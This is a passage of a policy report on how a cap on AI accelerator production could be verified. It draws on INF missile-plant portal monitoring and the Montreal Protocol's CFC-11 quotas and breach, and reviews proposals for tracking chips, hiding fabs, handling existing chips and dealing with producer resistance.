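Refusal would also be a serious problem in an industry with few plants, because each plant makes so many chips. The former display factory in Tainan should be able to package about 480,000 accelerators a month by the end of 2026, at 12 per wafer. If Taiwan or TSMC shut inspectors out for three months, more than 1.4 million could leave uncounted. Even if the factory was unchanged when inspectors returned, they would have to search data centres and warehouses around the world for the missing chips.

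The same problem has already arisen with Iran's uranium. The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning its cameras, seals and visits no longer give an unbroken record of where the material has been. Grossi said in June that if inspectors returned, their first task would be to check whether the old seals were intact and whether anything was missing. Finished accelerators would be harder to track down if their owners had installed them in servers around the world.

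Other governments could respond more quickly to a chip plant outside China that refused entry to inspectors than they can to Iran. Iran doesn't need a foreign supplier to keep the uranium it has already enriched, but chip plants depend on steady deliveries from other firms. An agreement could require suppliers to halt deliveries as soon as a plant shut inspectors out, without waiting for proof that it had exceeded its quota. This would be less effective against Chinese plants, which get more of what they need at home.

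## Missile factories and CFC plants: regimes that watched few producers

In 1987, governments signed two treaties that limited production in industries with only a few large producers. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September, restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December, banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Regulators enforced the Montreal Protocol mainly through company quotas and trade rules. Under the INF Treaty, each country sent inspectors to live near a missile plant in the other.

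### Two missiles that looked alike

The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 missiles but let it keep making the SS-25, whose range was too long for the treaty to cover. A plant in Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled both missiles and was still assembling SS-25s. The official American history, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Nobody looking at a closed canister could tell which missile it held, so the Soviet Union could have kept making SS-20s and passed them off as SS-25s.

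The negotiators chose portal monitoring, which means stationing inspectors permanently at a factory's gates to check what leaves. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. The first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived the same day at a plant in Magna, Utah. The United States had offered Magna, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile, to make the arrangement reciprocal.

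Thirty inspectors at one gate provide nearly 11,000 inspector days a year, compared with the roughly 14,000 days the IAEA spent in the field across all its sites in 2023.

The plant had one main gate and at most two other exits, which the inspectors watched with sensors. Its managers had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light. If a vehicle carried a permitted missile, they could measure the canister and scan what was inside. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and measure the missile's stages.

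The size limit greatly reduced the inspectors' work. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, but at first the Soviet inspectors had to look closely only at cargo at least 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres wide, the size of a Pershing II's first stage.

Opening eight canisters a year at Votkinsk would not have been enough to reliably find banned missiles. As an invented example, suppose the plant shipped 80 canisters a year and ten held banned missiles. Inspectors who opened eight at random would have had a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one canister held a banned missile, their chance would have been 10 per cent. The Americans therefore wanted to scan every missile with a large X-ray machine called CargoScan.

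### Secrets and costs

Soviet officials worried that the X-rays would also reveal secrets of the SS-25's design, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990). CargoScan was not ready for use until early 1990, more than a year and a half after the inspectors arrived, and even then the two sides disagreed about whether it was safe, how to run it and who would store the recordings.

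On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and Soviet officials would not let the Americans scan it. The inspectors watched it in their compound until 9 March, when plant officials took it away. The Americans had the canister opened and looked inside, but two more missiles left that day without a scan. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Teams from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk working out new procedures, and scanning began by the end of the month. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes the dispute as a rare low point for the treaty.

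The Congressional Budget Office estimated what the United States spent at the two plants, in 1990 dollars.

| Plant | Set-up | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk, where Americans inspected | $45–50 million | $10–20 million |
| Magna, where Americans were hosts | $105–110 million | $20–30 million |

Hosting inspectors cost more than sending them, partly because the United States reportedly spent about $100 million protecting communications near Magna from eavesdropping. CargoScan cost about $40 million, including its development.

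Chipmakers also have secrets to protect, so these figures may be a better guide to the cost of permanent inspection than the IAEA's average. Inspecting one plant as the Americans did at Votkinsk and hosting inspectors as they did at Magna would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, or roughly $75 million to $125 million in today's money. For 40 chip plants, that comes to $3 billion to $5 billion a year, at least 15 times what inspecting them would cost at the IAEA's average spending per site. The yearly cost per plant would still be no more than about half a per cent of the $25 billion it might cost to build one.

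### From checking missiles to counting them

INF monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. By then the Soviet Union and the United States had also signed START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons and allowed monitoring at missile plants. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, but Russia never used its own right to continuous monitoring, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001).

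Under INF, inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for a banned missile, and finding even one would have proved a breach. START permitted mobile long-range missiles, so inspectors had to count them. Brookings' *The End of START* explains that these missiles are hard to count once they are in the field, and that having inspectors at the plant gave the United States a good count. A production cap would be closer to START, since inspectors would have to count permitted accelerators as well as look for hidden ones.

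The last 20 American inspectors left the plant on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired, after Moscow refused to extend their stay, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). Americans had monitored the plant for 21 years. In RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009), a source close to the talks said Russia insisted that the next treaty exclude monitoring at missile factories. That treaty, New START, required only that each country notify the other within 48 hours when a missile left a plant, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

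### A red box and a cruise missile

*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) compares two later disputes about missiles that looked alike. In the first, Russia wanted to put several warheads on its Topol-M missile. START did not allow this for an existing type, so in 2007 Russia declared the modified missile a new type, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to look different, but the RS-24 was essentially identical to the Topol-M. The two governments agreed that Russia would paint a distinguishing mark on the launcher and attach a red box to the front of the canister. Podvig and Woolf think the missile could have counted as a serious violation, but Washington chose not to treat it as one.

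The other dispute ended the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later named as the 9M729. The treaty allowed Russia to test sea- and air-launched missiles at long range from a fixed launcher on land, but not to test or deploy the same missile on a mobile launcher. The United States believed that Russia had tested the 9M729 at long range from a fixed launcher and had also tested or deployed it on a mobile one. Russia denied that the missile in the long-range tests was the 9M729, and the United States never released its evidence that the two were identical. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

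INF inspections had ended 12 years before the Americans first raised the matter. Even if the inspections had continued, inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would not have seen the 9M729, because a different manufacturer, Novator, developed it. They would also have had trouble judging its range from the outside. A chip cap written in computing power would raise a similar problem, because two packages can look alike and run at different speeds. The problem would be easier to solve for chips, since inspectors could test a few from each batch.

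### Quotas for CFC makers

CFC production was concentrated, but less so than any of the main steps in making accelerators. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. A 1982 industry survey covered at least nine corporate groups in North America, Europe, Japan and Australia, including Allied Chemical, Hoechst, Akzo, Daikin and Asahi Glass. The Soviet Union had its own producers.

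US quotas roughly indicate the companies' relative size. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists each company's starting allowance for CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam. These allowances are rights to supply the American market, not shares of world production.

| Company | CFC-11 allowance, tonnes |
|---|---|
| DuPont | 32,054 |
| Allied-Signal | 22,684 |
| Elf Atochem | 21,740 |
| ICI Americas | 1,673 |
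| Hoechst Celanese | 185 |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose to regulate these producers instead of the many businesses that used CFCs, as the Federal Trade Commission noted in its comments on the plan. A company needed one allowance to make CFCs and another to sell them in the United States. The EPA then reduced the allowances over time and let companies trade them (EPA 1992). A seller lost 1 per cent more than it transferred, so if DuPont transferred the right to make 1,000 tonnes, its own allowance fell by 1,010 tonnes. A chip cap could likewise let foundries trade quotas while the total slowly fell.

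The Montreal Protocol limited both production and consumption. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100,000 tonnes, imported 10,000 and exported 30,000 had consumed 80,000. Gas that a country destroyed, or that chemical companies turned into something else, did not count. The protocol weighted each substance by how much it damaged ozone, and governments added up the weighted amounts. A cap on computing power would similarly count a fast accelerator as more than a slow one.

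The original limits required members to freeze CFC production at its 1986 level by 1989 and halve it by 1998, according to a summary from the Clinton White House. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had ten more years to comply. Members later tightened the schedule to a complete phase-out, which took effect worldwide in 2010.

Members also restricted trade with countries outside the agreement. From 1990 they could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They later banned imports of some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain any, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and decided this was impractical. These rules gave countries without CFC plants a strong reason to join, since nearly all the large suppliers were in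 member countries. Every UN member state eventually joined.

DuPont and the British company ICI at first opposed a binding agreement. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the chemical industry's later support helped make the Protocol a success. The large producers could expect to sell substitutes for the gases they gave up. TSMC and SK Hynix have nothing comparable to sell in place of accelerators and HBM, so governments would probably have to pay more compensation or use more coercion to get their support for a cap.

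The Protocol worked by the measure that matters most, emissions. Yearly emissions of CFC-11 fell from a peak of about 350,000 tonnes in the late 1980s to 54,000 between 2002 and 2012, according to *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018). Most of the remaining emissions leaked from old foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

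### The breach

CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so scientists can estimate the world's emissions from how quickly its concentration falls. Its average lifetime is about 57.5 years, which means natural processes destroy about 1.74 per cent of it each year. From 2002 to 2012 its concentration fell by only 0.85 per cent a year, so new emissions must have replaced the other 0.89 per cent. The atmosphere held very roughly 5.5 million tonnes, which puts emissions at about 49,000 tonnes a year.

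After 2012 the decline slowed, and by 2015–17 the concentration was falling by only 0.4 per cent a year, which implies emissions of 74,000 tonnes on the same rough calculation. Using a more detailed model that treats the northern and southern hemispheres separately, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes before the slowdown and 67,000 in 2014–16, a rise of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

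The slower decline could have had another cause, such as a change in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks it down. Using three-dimensional models of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues found that such changes could account for at most half of the apparent rise in emissions. The difference in concentration between the two hemispheres had also grown by 50 per cent, which was evidence of a new source in the north.

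Measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii narrowed down the location of the emissions. After 2012, autumn air samples with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Before then, the levels of those other gases had risen and fallen together, but CFC-11 had not varied with them.

Old foam was an unlikely source. About 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 remained in foam and equipment in 2008, but to explain the rise in emissions, the share escaping each year would have had to double within 15 years. Demolishing old buildings should have raised emissions first in rich countries, where builders had used most of the foam, but American emissions fell. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

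In 2019 another group of scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. They could not locate the rest because too few stations monitor the air from many other parts of the world. Environmental campaigners and journalists had already found Chinese foam makers still using CFC-11, partly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

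After the discovery, China increased its inspections and closed some illegal plants. Global emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below the average before the rise, and emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level. The treaty's members had asked their technical advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, to investigate, and the panel published its *Decision XXX/3 TEAP Task Force Report on Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* in September 2019.

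The measurements helped stop the breach, but more than five years passed between the start of the rise and the paper that announced it. At 13,000 tonnes a year, about 65,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 had escaped by then. An accelerator stays competitive for about five years, so a chip cap with the same detection delay could miss an entire generation of illegal chips.

### Few producers and few possible producers

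Producers far smaller than DuPont could have caused the breach. To make CFC-11, a plant reacts carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride over a catalyst. Hydrogen fluoride is dangerous, but chemical companies handle it routinely, and both ingredients have legal uses. A small workshop can make CFC-11 pure enough for foam, and a plant that makes certain legal refrigerants can switch to it. Thirteen small plants making 1,000 tonnes a year each, or about 3 tonnes a day, could have produced an amount equal to the whole rise in emissions, though actual production was probably higher because most of the gas stays in the foam for years.

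In the 1980s large companies dominated the CFC market because they could produce cheaply on a huge scale and already had the customers. Once they left, small producers no longer had to compete with them. The short list of producers before the ban was therefore a poor guide to who could enter the market afterwards.

A cap could have the same effect on the chip market, so a planner needs to count possible producers as well as current ones. EUV machines are the least like CFCs, because ASML will probably have no rival before the end of the decade, while packaging is the most like them, because an experienced company can add capacity fairly quickly.

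Even so, an illegal packager would have more trouble getting inputs than an illegal CFC plant. CFCs are made from carbon tetrachloride, a bulk chemical that many plants produce, while only a few firms make the logic dies and HBM that a packager needs. The CFC case is therefore a stronger argument against a cap on packaging alone than against one that also covers logic and memory.

The table compares the three products on ease of entry and on two other points that affected how well inspections worked.

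| | Missiles | CFC-11 | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a newcomer to start production | Years | Probably months | 12–18 months or more for packaging, many years for leading-edge logic |
| Telling banned from permitted products | Scan or open the canister | Simple chemical test | Scan for HBM; harder for chips without it |
| Evidence visible from afar | Flight tests, launchers | Gas in the air for decades | Almost none from the chip itself |

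### Chips at the gate

Portal monitoring worked at Votkinsk partly because missile stages are large and heavy, so inspectors could ignore nearly everything small or light that left the plant. An accelerator package fits in one hand and a van can carry thousands, so inspectors at a chip plant would have to check every box and probably every person who left. They would do better to count packages on the production line and use the gate as a second check, but this would require access inside the plant, which INF inspectors never had.

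An X-ray of a sealed box could show whether the packages inside contain HBM. But it might also reveal the layout of a customer's chip, and the company could object, as the Soviet Union did to CargoScan. Before the first shipment, negotiators would need to agree on what the scanner may record, which was still in dispute at Votkinsk when the railcar was at the gate.

For accelerators without HBM, an agreement could require a visible mark or a tag that is hard to copy, much as Russia's red box distinguished the RS-24. In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office described a similar idea, in which inspectors would tag permitted missiles as they left the plant, so any untagged missile would be evidence of secret production. Tags on accelerators would also help inspectors in data centres, but they would not stop a plant from shipping untagged chips to a country that did not allow inspections.

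### Evidence from a distance

In the early 1980s, American satellites spotted a Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where another arms treaty did not allow it. The United States raised the matter in 1983, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar in 1989. A large new fab would be about as hard to hide. Satellites could also see many of the buildings and power connections of a very large data centre, but they could not count the accelerators inside or tell when they were made.

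Atmospheric monitoring would help less with chips than it did with CFCs. Fabs release small amounts of long-lived fluorinated gases, which monitoring stations can detect, but fabs that make phone chips release them too. Monitoring might help to reveal an undeclared fab in a region with few others, but it could not show that a declared plant in Taiwan had made 10,000 more accelerators than allowed.

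## Proposals to track or halt chip production at the factories

Several groups of researchers have proposed slowing or stopping AI development through the few firms that produce the chips. Their plans range from a registry of what each factory makes to a complete ban on new accelerators.

### What producers would have to do

The most detailed plan is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe. The treaty would ban large training runs, move most AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict some AI research. Article VI covers the chip factories.

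Under Article VI of the proposed treaty, a new international body would track each accelerator from HBM and logic production through testing, packaging and assembly until it was installed in a declared data centre. The body would also monitor key inputs such as EUV machines. Any plant where it could not track chips properly would have to stop making accelerators until the problem was fixed. The treaty's Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, could also limit the world's yearly output. The limit would allow enough production to replace old chips and expand modestly, but not to build up a surplus that a country could use after leaving the agreement.

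Article VI would normally let members trade accelerators with each other, but every transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the whole Council's consent. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule for equipment by reasoning that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that built up its own production and then left the agreement could keep making chips for many more. The rule would let either the United States or China stop ASML from delivering a machine to TSMC. That veto could limit output even if the Council never agreed on a numerical cap.

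If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved impossible, the fallback would be to ban all new accelerators. Inspectors would no longer have to track new chips around the world, but they would still have to check that fabs were making other products or had closed. Scher and colleagues prefer monitored production because people could use the new chips for permitted kinds of AI.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system called a "Compute Pause Button". Suppliers would declare the destinations of critical equipment and materials, such as EUV machines, photoresist and the tools for making HBM. Chipmakers would report their output, specifications and sales to a global registry, and inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs, customs documents and the purchases of large cloud companies.

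Governments could use the registry to enforce production quotas, though it would not limit production by itself. Each government would divide its quota among its own chipmakers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs. A firm that exceeded its quota could lose its licence or its supply of tools and design software. Al Ramiah and colleagues give the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of governments that would set quotas, but a worldwide limit would also need China.

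The other two proposals place fewer direct demands on producers. Koopmanschap and Barten test whether plans like these could work, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends steps governments could take now to keep the option of restraining AI later. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty.

### The case that tracking would work

Koopmanschap and Barten's argument about new chips has four steps:

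1. Every new accelerator passes through a few fabs, memory plants and packaging plants, so inspectors can track each one from the start.
2. Governments can refuse to let chips and chipmaking equipment go anywhere outside the agreement.
3. If tracking fails, governments can halt production, because there are so few plants to close.
4. Nobody can build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, so no large source of new chips would escape.

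The paper's claim that TSMC's advanced packaging has no alternative of comparable scale is already slightly out of date, because ASE, Amkor and Intel have been catching up during 2026. Inspectors would therefore have to visit more plants than the paper suggests, though still only a few dozen.

Halting production would be easy to verify. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a fab has shut down. But if a fab's owner shut inspectors out, governments could not tell which wafers were for accelerators and would have to stop all of the fab's advanced production. Going by the 2025 shares, that would mean losing about seven wafers for phones, PCs and other products for every accelerator wafer stopped. The owner would know that governments were reluctant to accept this loss.

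Closing HBM lines or packaging plants would do much less damage to other industries than closing a fab, because most of what those lines and plants produce goes into accelerators. A threat to halt production there is therefore more believable.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, though they warn that these may stop an agreement before any technical limit does. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

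The sovereignty problem could be serious for Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan accepts inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA. But under their draft, the United States and China would also carry out their own checks. Taiwan might have to let Chinese officials into TSMC's most advanced fabs, or Beijing might have to trust other inspectors.

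### Hiding a fab

Koopmanschap and Barten say a fab for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult to create. Complexity is a more convincing reason than size, because a fab that supplied one secret project could be fairly small.

Suppose a government wanted to make chips with the combined computing power of 100,000 H100s each year. It could use DUV machines to make something like Huawei's Ascend 910C on a 7-nanometre process. If half the dies worked, each wafer would provide enough dies for 20 accelerators, equal to about 16 H100s. The fab would need about 6,300 wafers a year, or 16,000 if only a fifth of the dies worked. One immersion DUV machine could print about 20,000 wafers a year at its rated speed, though in practice the fab would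 probably need two or three.

A few lithography machines could fit inside an ordinary factory, and the public learned about China's prototype EUV machine only months after engineers had finished it. Electricity use might not expose a small fab either. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a utility can see a steady 10-megawatt load in its records, but that the load could come from a data centre, a paper mill or a chemical plant.

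Running the rest of the production line would be much harder. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites OECD figures of more than 1,000 process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A fab also needs spare parts, service engineers and constant adjustments. Because so few companies make the tools and photoresist must be replaced regularly, a secret fab would leave a long record of orders. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments also keep track of people who know how to design or make advanced chips, since a secret project would struggle without them.

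These obstacles would stop most countries. They are weakest in China, which already has the machines and 7-nanometre production lines. But a Chinese government that wanted to cheat would probably find it easier to divert wafers from a declared fab than to build a hidden one. The secret project above would need only 1 to 2 per cent of SMIC's yearly capacity at 7 nanometres and below. Careful counting at declared fabs would therefore be at least as important as looking for hidden ones.

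*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines checks that would help to track or halt chip production. Factories would report their chipmaking machines as well as their chips. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines, compare the building with its declared design, and watch the gates for equipment and construction materials.

Estimates of how long a determined country would need to make AI chips secretly are still lacking. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as open questions how quickly China or North Korea could secretly make an H100-class chip, and whether chips from older fabs would perform 1.3 times or 5 times worse. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to become practical if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, because simpler fabs would then be good enough. They think hidden data centres would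 become a problem first, because data centres are smaller and easier to disguise than fabs.

A method of making AI chips without a huge fab would threaten a cap more seriously. Barnett thinks such a method is unlikely to appear soon, because new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. But Scher and Thiergart warn that extremely capable AI might find one.

### The chips that already exist

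A production cap would not affect accelerators already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2025 data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips in these last two groups, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The total is now higher because factories have kept producing chips.

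Even a small share of those missing chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations for training one model. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100s to stay outside monitored data centres because they estimate that 16 would take two years to reach the limit. The table scales up their estimate. The last column summarises how visible Koopmanschap and Barten think each data centre would be if its owner did not try to hide it.

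| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 4 months | Fits in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | Cooling resembles a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 28 hours | Satellites can usually find it |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 hours | Difficult to hide even on purpose |

A thousand old chips could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks. Some other proposals set their limit at 10²⁷ calculations, which would take a thousand H100s 32 years to reach and 10,000 of them more than three years. A small hidden data centre would matter much less under those proposals.

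Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't ignore old chips, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Some people think old chips can be ignored because new ones will soon vastly outnumber them, but a strict cap would prevent that. The draft treaty would give members 120 days to find, list and move into declared facilities every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

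Old chips wear out slowly. If accelerators last five years, replacing the existing 20.2 million would take about 4 million new ones a year, less than a sixth of the 26 million that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027. A cap that allowed only replacements would therefore cut the industry's output severely and still leave most existing chips running for years. Replacing chips one for one would also raise total computing power, because Nvidia's average 2026 accelerator is about as powerful as four H100s.

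Better software makes existing chips more useful too. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, training such a model would take 1/27 as many chips. Barnett cites estimates as high as a 60-fold improvement each year. At these rates, a cap on chips alone would delay AI progress for only a limited time, which is one reason the draft treaty also restricts research.

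### Telling accelerators from other chips

Inspectors need to know which chips qualify as accelerators before they can count them. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition to a future annex. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a threshold based on computing density, memory bandwidth or scores on a standard test. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria in American export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size and whether its maker markets it for data centres. They note that the United States has already had to revise these criteria.

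Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming GPUs out of their analysis, but Scher and Thiergart warn that somebody might learn to train large models on many of them at once. If so, a cap that excluded gaming GPUs would miss a large source of computing power, but including them would affect millions of ordinary buyers.

Inspectors at a fab could check designs instead of working out what each wafer is for. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes the option of letting fabs make only authorised designs. Every chip design needs its own set of masks, so inspectors could register each set and check that wafers matched it. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar review for security features on chips, in which a few experts from each country would examine designs and test random samples under strict secrecy.

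Al Ramiah and colleagues would have chipmakers record every batch of wafers, which would make random checks practical. The world's 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers a year would make about 130,000 batches of 25, of which perhaps 120,000 would be for products other than accelerators. If a foundry disguised 100 accelerator batches as phone chips, it could get about 80,000 working dies the size of an H100's, assuming 65 fitted on each wafer and half worked. Inspectors who checked 1 per cent of the batches at random would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one disguised batch. Checking 3 per cent, or about ten batches a day worldwide, would raise that chance to 95 per cent.

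Random checks would require companies that make no accelerators to show their designs to inspectors. Phone-chip designers would probably object strongly, and some might move work to older processes or to a foundry outside the agreement to avoid the checks.

### When a producer resists

Firms that many others depend on are easy to find, but they also have more bargaining power. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation. Chipmakers would have similar reasons to lobby, and no other foundry could quickly replace TSMC if it stopped cooperating.

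Chipmakers would probably resist a strict cap more than a modest one. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare chip quotas to those of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinates production. A modest cap could be profitable. If accelerator sales fell by 20 per cent and prices rose by more than 25 per cent, revenue would increase while production costs fell. Nvidia and other designers might keep much of the gain, but foundries and memory makers could demand a share.

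Chipmakers would find deep cuts much harder to accept, and a complete ban would leave them with no accelerators to sell. Governments could compensate them. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which used subsidies and penalties to make American farmers grow less.

Governments could also threaten to cut off a chipmaker's tools and materials. A cutoff would hurt phone and PC makers too, so governments would do better to agree on payment and inspection terms with chipmakers before a cap begins.

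### Concentrating production or spreading it out

Barnett advises governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated, because inspectors can track new chips more easily when they come from fewer places. Governments would use export controls to stop chipmaking equipment from spreading to more countries, or at least to let it spread only to countries likely to accept inspections later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this concentration may not last, so engineers must finish slow projects, such as building usage meters into chips, while the supply chain is still concentrated.

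Many governments are instead trying to get more chip factories built at home. The United States has used the CHIPS Act to subsidise new fabs, which cost tens of billions of dollars each, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. Japan is backing Rapidus. These governments have good reasons. A war, blockade or major earthquake in Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of leading-edge logic chips. Countries without fabs also have little reason to accept permanent dependence on a few suppliers, especially after watching the United States use China's dependence against it.

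New fabs complicate a cap less when they open in countries that would have to join it anyway. TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan add sites to inspect, but a cap meant to last would already require the American and Japanese governments to take part. A new fab in a country that refused inspections would do far more damage, because it could supply accelerators outside the cap for many years.

New fabs may be easier to inspect than old ones. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA advises on how to design nuclear facilities so that they are simpler and cheaper to inspect. Governments that subsidise fabs could ask for similar features, such as fewer exits, good positions for cameras and production records in a standard format.

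Barnett's advice is hardest to apply to China. The export controls meant to keep production concentrated have also encouraged China to build a separate supply chain, which adds to the number of producers a cap must cover. To encourage countries to join, the draft treaty lets members buy accelerators and, with the Council's approval, chipmaking equipment, while normally denying both to non-members. This incentive is strong for a country with no chip industry but weaker for China, which can already make its own accelerators, although China might still greatly value access to ASML's EUV machines.
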